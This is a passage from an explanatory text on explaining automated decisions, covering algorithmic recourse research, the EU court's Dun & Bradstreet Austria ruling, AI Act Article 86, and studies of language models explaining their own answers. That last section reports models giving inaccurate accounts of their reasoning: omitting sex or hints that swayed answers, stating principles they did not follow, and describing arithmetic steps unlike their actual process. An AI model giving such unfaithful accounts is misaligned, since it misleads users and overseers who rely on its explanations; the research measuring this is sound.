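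Advice aimed at acceptance can fail to make applicants qualified, even when every feature is a cause and nobody can game the model. In a simulation with these conditions, only 41% to 49% of the people who followed such advice became qualified, because the search for changes to recommend stops once the predicted chance passes 50%.

Aiming at improvement can also guarantee acceptance. Suppose an action makes people qualified with probability γ, the model accepts anyone whose predicted chance is above t, and its predictions stay accurate for people who have acted. The share accepted is then at least

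(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90%. The predictions must average 0.95. They can be at most 1 for accepted people and at most 0.5 for refused people, so at most 10% of people can be refused.

The person doesn't always want improvement. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model does something morally questionable. They also give the example of someone turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. An explanation that mentions the country would help this person challenge the decision, but advice to get vaccinated would not.

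### When the bank has a different model

Suppose the first applicant saves $30,000, as the counterfactual explanation advised, and reapplies a year later. The bank has retrained its model in the meantime and now requires

2 × salary + savings ≥ 190,000

This rule might be just as accurate as the old one, and it would also have refused her originally, with a score of 175,000. With savings of $30,000 she scores 180,000, so the bank refuses her again. The raise to $85,000 would have worked under both rules, since it brings her savings to $28,000 and her score under the new rule to 198,000.

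Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for advice that works for a whole range of models. They start with the most accurate model, whose weights are θ̂, and consider every model whose error is at most ε higher. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around θ̂. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

The first term is the best model's score. The second is a safety margin, in which H measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from θ̂. If the error grows slowly, very different models fit the data almost equally well and the margin has to be large. For example, a model might have one feature with a best weight of 2, but any weight from 1.9 to 2.1 is nearly as accurate. An applicant then needs a value of 1.5 to score 3 under the best model, and about 1.58 to score at least 3 under all of them.

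The guarantee covers the models in the ellipsoid, which may not match the true set of accurate models. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer's weights, so a network the bank retrains from scratch may fall outside the guarantee.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, starts from a list of models, which can be of different types, and repeatedly adjusts the advice to suit the models that it works worst for. Jabbari compared this method with ElliCE using 24 linear models, then tested the advice on 50 new ones. The table shows how often the advice worked for every model in the group:

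| Data set | Jabbari's method, 24 known models | Jabbari's method, 50 new models | ElliCE, 24 known models | ElliCE, 50 new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% | 99% | 25.5% | 27% |
| COMPAS | 94% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about late loan payments, Jabbari's advice worked under all 24 known models but never under all 50 new ones. The new models favored ElliCE because Jabbari drew them from ElliCE's ellipsoid. ElliCE still did badly on German Credit, where applicants could make only limited changes. A bank can't tell which method is better for its applicants without testing both on its own data.

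### When everyone follows the advice

Advice can also change the data that the next model learns from. König and colleagues retrained their Covid model on equal numbers of visitors from before and after the use of cough drops. The new model rejected all unvaccinated visitors, with or without symptoms.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when people actually improve. In one example, an employer wants applicants who are at least 50% likely to be qualified. Among people without a degree, 45% are qualified, and exactly those people are active on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. The model therefore accepts anyone who is active, so the applicants it refuses all lack a degree and are unqualified. If they get a degree, 18% of them become qualified.

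Now suppose the employer retrains the model on 800 original records and 200 records of refused applicants who went on to get a degree. The original records include 400 people with degrees, 220 of them qualified. Only 36 of the 200 added applicants are qualified. In total, 256 of the 600 people with degrees (43%) are qualified, so the new model refuses everyone with a degree.

König and colleagues prove that advice can't undermine itself in this way if there are no hidden common causes and neither the model nor the advice uses any effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. But such effects are often good predictors, so leaving them out can make the model less accurate.

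They also ran simulations in which a third of the retraining data came from people who had followed advice. In one simulation based on real college data, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. The rate didn't change in any of the simulations for people who followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the simulations show what happens when gaming is easier than improving, but not how common that situation is.

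### More applicants than loans

If the number of loans is fixed, advice can fail even when the model stays the same. Suppose ten applicants score 90, 80, 70, 62, 58, 55, 50, 40, 30 and 20, and the bank has four loans, so the pass mark is 62. It advises the three applicants who scored 58, 55 and 50 to reach 62, and they all do. Four people with a score of 62 now compete for one loan. If the bank chooses among them at random, each has a 25% chance, including the person who would have got the loan before.

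*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing both whom to advise and how far above the old pass mark they should aim. In tests on four real and two simulated data sets, lenders usually accepted 40% of applicants. When everyone who could reach the old pass mark was told to do so, their effort hardly raised their chances. Higher targets worked better for people who could make the effort to reach them. On Californian income data, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 standard deviations increased the share of refused people who later succeeded from 9.6% to 51.4%.

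With a fixed number of places, applicants who succeed this way take places that others would have received. The benefits also differed between men and women. On another set of income data, the method produced advice to act for 84% of the eligible men but only 67% of the eligible women. Acceptance rose by 23 percentage points among refused men and by 11 among refused women.

### Uncertain causes and missing entries

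Causal advice requires a causal graph, and several graphs may fit the same data, as with Cheryl's potassium deficiency. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings may reduce her debt, or whose debt may prevent her from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly works under either graph but takes slightly more effort.

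With more variables, there may be no action that works under every graph. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in systems of 20 variables, each with 20 possible graphs, and tried a strict and a relaxed requirement:

| Advice had to work under | People who received advice | People whose advice worked in the true system |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

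Relaxing the requirement meant that more people received advice but fewer succeeded, because the true graph could be one of the four under which the advice failed. A second check against the fitted models did not prevent these failures, since all 436 recommendations had passed it.

Relaxing the requirement worked better in a partly simulated loan study with eight possible graphs, where applicants couldn't change their savings directly. The strict requirement produced advice for 19 of 1,000 applicants, while requiring success under half the graphs produced advice for 202, and more people succeeded. Both studies assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that there are no hidden common causes.

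Missing data in an applicant's record can also make the advice wrong. Suppose the bank doesn't know the first applicant's savings and fills in an average of $27,000. She then seems to be 15,000 points short, and the bank tells her to save another $3,000. But she actually has $25,000, so saving $3,000 more brings her to $28,000 and a score of 215,000, and the bank refuses her again.

Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, measured this problem for ten methods on data about wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant. They deleted values at random, filled the gaps in three standard ways, and then applied the recommended changes to the true values. Five of the methods were robust ones, which researchers had designed mainly to cope with changes in the model. The median share of recommendations that worked was:

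| Values missing per case | Robust methods | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.589 |

A safety margin against one kind of error therefore gives some protection against another. Only one other method did as well as the robust ones, and it was designed for missing values. None of the data sets concerns loans. Leofante and colleagues also point out that there may be no decision to explain when a loan application is incomplete.

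### What robustness costs the applicant

Robust advice usually requires more effort, which can be more than some people can manage. Jabbari measured this on German Credit with 24 linear models and a budget of 2, roughly a change of two standard deviations in one feature. On average, 92.5% of refused people could satisfy a given model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model when allowed a different action for each, and 57.2% could do so with a single action. With a budget of 5, the method found a single action that satisfied every model for 99.7%.

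Leofante and colleagues found that all the robust methods recommended larger changes than a method that simply minimises the change. Among the robust methods, those with more reliable advice tended to recommend larger changes.

More effort doesn't always lead to more acceptances. In one of Jabbari's tests with competing applicants, giving each person their own target required an average effort of 1.11 standard deviations. Giving everyone the same target led to about as many acceptances with an effort of 0.61.

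The lender could take on some of this risk by promising to honour its advice. König and colleagues argue that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date. If the advice makes applicants more likely to repay, the promise costs the lender little, and applicants don't need a safety margin in case the model changes. But if it only helps them game the current model, the promise commits the lender to decisions it knows are wrong.

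## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria ruling: what a person refused by an algorithm must be told

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, rated her a poor credit risk. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025) on how much people in the EU can find out about automated decisions.

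### A good score and a refusal

The woman, known in the case as CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything else. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that she couldn't understand from that information how the company had arrived at the score. The decision was final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had already done enough.

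CK then sued the city in Vienna's administrative court, which noticed a worse problem. According to the information the company had given her, her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. The explanation therefore probably described a different calculation.

The court's expert concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
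- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law entitled her to this much information, even if it included trade secrets and other people's data.

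### Why a formula is not enough

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court relied largely on the purpose of the right. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

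The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court ruled that a company can't meet this standard just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail. It also can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't require it.

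The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had attributed to equal weighting. A company that explains its model with LIME risks a similar mismatch, because LIME's formula only approximates the model.

The bank example from the start shows how the main kinds of explanation compare. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. She scores 52 but needs 62.

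| What the bank tells her | Does she learn which data it used? | Does she learn what would have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the average applicant, she lost 2 points for age, 8 for income and 6 for balance | Yes | No |
| She would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000 | Only the balance | One change |
| She would have got it with a balance of $14,000, an income of $62,500 or an age of 72 | Yes | One change for each feature |

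The third explanation comes closest to what the Court suggested. The Court objected to complex formulas, so the bank's whole formula might also be acceptable because it has only three terms, but the 941 weights of the law school network would not be.

A list of single changes doesn't always reveal every input. Under the loan rule with a job, savings and a guarantor, an applicant who has all three would still be approved if she lost only her savings, so the bank would have to tell her separately that it considered them. If the bank relied on Shapley values to show which data it had used, it would need marginal filling, because conditional filling can give credit to data the model ignores.

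### A duty to describe the model

The ruling requires claims about the model. An applicant who is told that she would have got the loan at 72 can't change her age, but she can object that the bank counts it. The Court's reasons all concern uses of this kind, since people need to check that their data are correct, have mistakes corrected, and challenge the decision. A different part of Article 15 already entitles them to see the data, and an explanation helps them tell which mistakes affected the decision.

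The judgment doesn't require a company to advise people on recourse. It also doesn't require Dun & Bradstreet to show, as part of its explanation, that its factors predict who pays their phone bill. CK could raise this issue when she contests the decision, but she would need evidence about real customers, which a description of the model doesn't contain.

The ruling also shows why the distinction between how-questions and why-questions matters in practice. The Court rejected a full account of the program's steps, although "procedure and principles" sounds like a request for one. It was willing to accept a description of how the result depends on the data, which is usually more useful to a person who wants to contest a refusal.

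### Who decides what is a trade secret

Even a simple explanation can reveal part of a company's formula. A competitor who knows that the bank's model is a weighted sum of its features can work out from the two changes above, $12,500 more income or $10,000 more balance, that a dollar of income counts 0.8 times as much as a dollar of balance. With a counterfactual for age as well, the competitor would know the relative weights of all three features.

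The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but it didn't let them decide what to withhold. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs both sides' interests and may order full or partial disclosure, but protecting a secret shouldn't mean that the person learns nothing.

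This has to happen case by case. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data whenever access would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion. CK therefore has no automatic right to see the formula or other people's scores, but Dun & Bradstreet can't withhold them merely by calling them secret.

### The American list of reasons

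In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The "principal reasons" that lenders traditionally report resemble a feature attribution without the numbers. The lender ranks the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each and lists the top ones.

Removing the first reason on such a list would not necessarily have changed the decision. Suppose a lender gives 10 points for owning a home and 1 point for every $2,000 of income, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. Eighty percent of applicants own a home and the average income is $60,000, so applicants average 8 points for housing and 30 for income. A woman who rents and earns $50,000 gets 0 for housing and 25 for income.

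| | Her points | Average points | Difference | Her total if she changed only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 0 | 8 | −8 | 35 if she owned a home |
| Income | 25 | 30 | −5 | 40 if she earned $80,000 |

The top-ranked reason for her refusal is that she doesn't own a home. But the lender would still have refused her if she had owned one. With an income of $80,000, she would have got the loan while renting. The ranking correctly describes how she compares with the average applicant, but it would mislead her if she took it as a list of things to fix. An explanation of the kind the European court suggested would have included the $80,000 figure.

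On 12 May 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars on how these duties apply to AI, along with dozens of other documents. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when complex algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. The second circular dealt with lenders' use of the bureau's sample forms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's policy is to reissue even lawful guidance only where this is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026, lists no active guidance on explaining algorithmic credit decisions.

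The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal of the circulars didn't change. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, must send a notice (second circular, Federal Register, 2024).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

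The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

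Credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and the pricing of life and health insurance are on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government. Article 86 is meant to reach further than the GDPR right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. For example, it would cover a decision by a loan officer who looks at each case properly but relies mainly on a score.

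The difference is smaller than it was when legislators drafted Article 86. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company's decision depends heavily on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that much of the need for a separate right has disappeared. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so somebody in CK's position would normally use the GDPR. The new right will probably have a limited practical effect, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

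It isn't obvious when people can start to use Article 86. Shortly before the AI Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for the listed uses, including access to essential services, as 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

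Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. For systems on the market before the new date, the Act applies to the organisations that provide or use them only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The exceptions are the Act's outright bans and a 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system that private lenders use today. A refused applicant could then rely on Article 86 from December 2027 at the earliest, and only against a lender with a new or substantially redesigned system. A court might read the provisions more generously, but until one does, the GDPR right is the safer basis for a claim.

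### Is accuracy enough?

Supporters of these duties argue that people need explanations to use their other rights. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The argument is plausible, but CK's case shows its limits. She won a final court decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month. Explanations may also reassure people more than they help them, as in the drink-driving experiment.

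The opposing argument is that people mainly need correct decisions. Suppose one lender's model is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 applicants and nobody can explain it, while another's is wrong about 80 but anyone can understand it. Applicants as a group are better off with the first lender unless at least 30 of those 80 people use their explanations to get the decision corrected. We accept this reasoning in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials and experience showed that it was effective.

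This is a reasonable argument against requiring readable models where they are less accurate. It is much weaker against the duty to explain in CK's case, because a lender can explain an opaque model without changing it. Accuracy suffers only if people use the explanations to game the model, like the visitors who took cough drops to get past the Covid check.

Accuracy is also hard to measure for the people who most want an explanation, those who were refused. A drug trial follows both the patients who get the drug and those who don't, but a lender sees only whether the people it accepts repay. The phone company will never know whether CK would have paid her €10 a month. Even a model that is usually right can be wrong about someone because of a mistake in their file, and its average error rate won't help them find the mistake.

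Regulators could address some of this by testing models on a random sample of applicants whom lenders accept regardless of their scores, and everyone could check their own file. These measures would probably prevent more bad decisions than individual explanations do, since they don't depend on each refused person complaining. But a person who finds a wrong address in her file still needs to know whether the correct one would have changed the result, and the company can find out by running the model again with it.

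## Language models that explain their own answers

A user can ask a language model to explain its answer. The reply is a post hoc explanation that needs no separate software, takes seconds and usually sounds sensible. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the process that produced the answer.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier research. Researchers asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was 54, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The researchers asked 100 times, then swapped the candidates' sexes and asked again.

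| | Chose A | Chose B | Explanations that gave sex as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a man, B is a woman | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| A is a woman, B is a man | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The model usually chose the woman, but its explanations mentioned only things like skills and age. One explanation for choosing A was that her age probably gave her more experience, although A was just as old in the version where the model usually chose B. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it includes something that didn't. These explanations are incomplete, and nobody could have discovered that from a single answer.

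### Edits that should change the answer

Counterfactuals are the easiest self-explanations to check. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a text and record its answer.
2. Ask it to edit the text as little as possible so that its answer would change.
3. Give it the edited text in a new conversation and record its answer again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the example of a review that calls a film dull and predictable. A model classifies the review as negative, then rewrites it to call the film engaging and enjoyable. If the model classifies the new version as positive, the counterfactual is true. The second classification needs a new conversation because the first could influence it.

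A true counterfactual can still be unhelpful. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, but would predict low risk at 128 or below. If the model's explanation is that it would have predicted low risk at 110, that is true, but his doctor may think his blood pressure would have to be far below 128 to change the prediction. If the explanation gives 133 instead, it is false, because the model would still predict high risk at that pressure.

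Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models make both kinds of mistake. They tested seven models on three tasks, which were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used two to four features and had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers could therefore run every model on every input and find the nearest one that would change its answer. They then asked the models for counterfactuals, first without any limit on size and then with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work. These are the results for o3, an OpenAI model:

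| | No limit on size | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer | 100% | About 40% |
| Average overshoot, income | 16% | 2% |
| Average overshoot, house prices | 42% | 1% |
| Average overshoot, heart disease | 50% | 2% |

Overshoot is how much further a successful edit went than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two inputs. When edits could be any size, o3 often made extreme ones. When the task was to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, 46% of its edits produced the largest house possible, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When o3 had to make the smallest change that would work, most of its edits were too small. The other models had the same problem. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

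Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. OpenAI's o3 correctly picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials, so the cause wasn't an inability to compare distances. They also reworded the income question in 50 ways for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed with every wording, which suggests that unstable answers weren't the main cause either.

The models may not predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while producing counterfactuals. None addressed whether an edit would change the model's own answer, and many referred to some external model instead. Instructions to make such predictions raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

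In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on explanations based on the models' own behaviour. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. They used the most influential words to write sample explanations and trained two older models on 50,000 of them. On short positive or negative messages, the share of one-word edits that changed the larger model's answer rose from 30% to 60%. Training on one style of explanation also improved others. For example, a model trained to name the most important word became better at editing the text to change its answer.

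A simpler remedy is to check each edit before showing it to anyone. The search that Wachter and colleagues used for law students avoids the problem because it runs the network on every change it considers. Software could do the same with a language model's suggestions, though it would have to run the model more often.

### Larger models and more human-looking edits

Kalyvas and colleagues ran the three-step test on ten open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative and decide whether one statement follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, this share was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. It can't keep rising at that rate for long, since the largest models are already near 90%.

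Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The results probably differ because film reviews are easier to edit. Replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" would change almost anyone's classification, so a model can succeed by using general knowledge about reviews, but such knowledge doesn't reveal the exact floor area at which one particular model starts to predict a price above $1.5 million. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the text an edit changed, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

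They compared three ways of asking for the edit. The first was a plain request, the second continued the conversation in which the model had given its answer, and the third asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. They also measured how many of the changes fell on words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. Averaging their results over both tasks gives:

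| Request | Changed the answer, all ten models | Changed the answer, three largest Qwen models | Changes on words people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 62% | 90% | 40% |
| Same conversation | 65% | 91% | 43% |
| List the words first | 63% | 84% | 46% |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words first makes edits look more human but less faithful. The edits did look more human across the models. They were less faithful for the three largest Qwen models and in comparison with the same-conversation method, but over all ten models the listing method did about as well as the plain request. An edit can look more like a person's reasoning without being a better guide to the model, and a reader who judges explanations by how sensible they seem would miss this.

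### Predicting the next answer

An explanation can be useful without giving the exact point at which an answer changes. If a model attributes a heart disease prediction to the patient's age, a doctor can guess that a much younger patient would get a different prediction. Simulatability is the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation (predicting the output for a given input) from counterfactual simulation (predicting what the model would do if the input were different).

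In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 7,000 pairs of similar questions from existing data on subjects such as diabetes, income and traffic dilemmas. The model under test answered the first question in each pair and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, then guessed its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

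The measure they introduced is normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right about 800 of 1,000 answers without the explanations and 860 with them. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. An NSG of 100% means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0% means they don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions worse.

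All 18 models had a positive NSG, ranging from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average NSG was 43% on one set of diabetes questions but only 6% on the traffic dilemmas. Larger Qwen models had higher scores, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Even perfect explanations couldn't have produced an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have reached 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 36% and 35%, so this variation explains only part of the shortfall.

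Using language models as predictors also affects the scores. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had predictors guess the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the right category would have scored 50%. But predictors that saw only the category names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have made the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong. Adding explanations changed few of their guesses.

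NSG subtracts whatever the predictors get right without explanations, so this doesn't inflate the results of Mayne and colleagues. It could make them too low, since a predictor that relies on its own reading of the question may not use a good explanation. Poché and colleagues also found that scores can be too high. When they replaced category names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the best-scoring explanations just revealed which name belonged to which label and contained nothing about how the model sorts texts.

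### A rule against active measures

Explanations that help on average can still be badly wrong in particular cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest of the ten models for which they list results.

One such case was a traffic dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing four men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this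 question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in an online summary that GPT-5.2's explanations never mentioned gender.

This resembles the nurse example, but most misleading explanations in the study didn't seem to hide a bias. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people in a pair differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the main difficulty is describing how the most relevant facts affect an answer.

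### Whether models have inside information

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
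|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than explanations from another model in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. If one predicts heart disease because of a patient's age and another because of the same patient's cholesterol, the second model's explanation will be a poor guide to what the first would predict for a younger patient.

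The models may therefore have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. This information could come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model may also have some access to the process that produced its answer, or may have learned facts about its own behaviour in training. Their experiment can't show whether either or both of these are true.

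The advantage is only 2 to 4 percentage points. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from any capable model that saw the question and answer.

These results are compatible with the earlier failures on counterfactuals. An explanation that correctly identifies age as important improves predictions of the model's answers for much younger patients, even if the model can't state the age at which its answer would change.

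### Newer models and harder questions

Luo and colleagues have since measured NSG for three newer open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B, using 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which knew her material. They also tested two of the models on questions with a hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options, keeping only those where the hint had changed the model's answer.

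| Model | NSG, stereotype questions | NSG, questions with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | −8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5% | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | −19% |

On the questions with hints, the explanations made predictions worse, although for Qwen3.5-9B the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The models rarely mentioned the hint that had changed their answers. The researchers chose questions on which incomplete explanations were likely, so these scores don't show that newer models explain themselves worse than older ones. All three models are also fairly small, so the scores are weak evidence about the successors of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

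How faithful an explanation appears also depends on the measure. Luo and colleagues also compared how much each fact in a question affected the answer with how often the explanations gave it as a reason. On the stereotype questions, the correlation for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.78, which looks good, but its NSG was only 1%. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially.

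Luo and colleagues propose changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation didn't use, and the first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation. In the nurse example, this would remove the candidates' sexes. On the questions with hints, the method raised NSG from −8% to 21% for Qwen3.5-9B and from −19% to 13% for Gemma-4-12B. It can't correct an unsound explanation, because a fact that the explanation mentions stays in the question whether or not it affects the answer. It also requires the second model to delete the right facts.

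### How a model adds 36 and 59

All these tests concern why-questions, since they check how a model's answer depends on its input. A self-explanation may also answer a how-question by describing the steps between input and answer, and predicting the model's outputs is a poor test of whether that description is accurate.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced patterns of activity inside the model and found two paths that work at the same time:

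- One path estimates the size of the total. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at roughly 92.
- The other works out the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which gives a total ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and this is the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn in school. According to this explanation, it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

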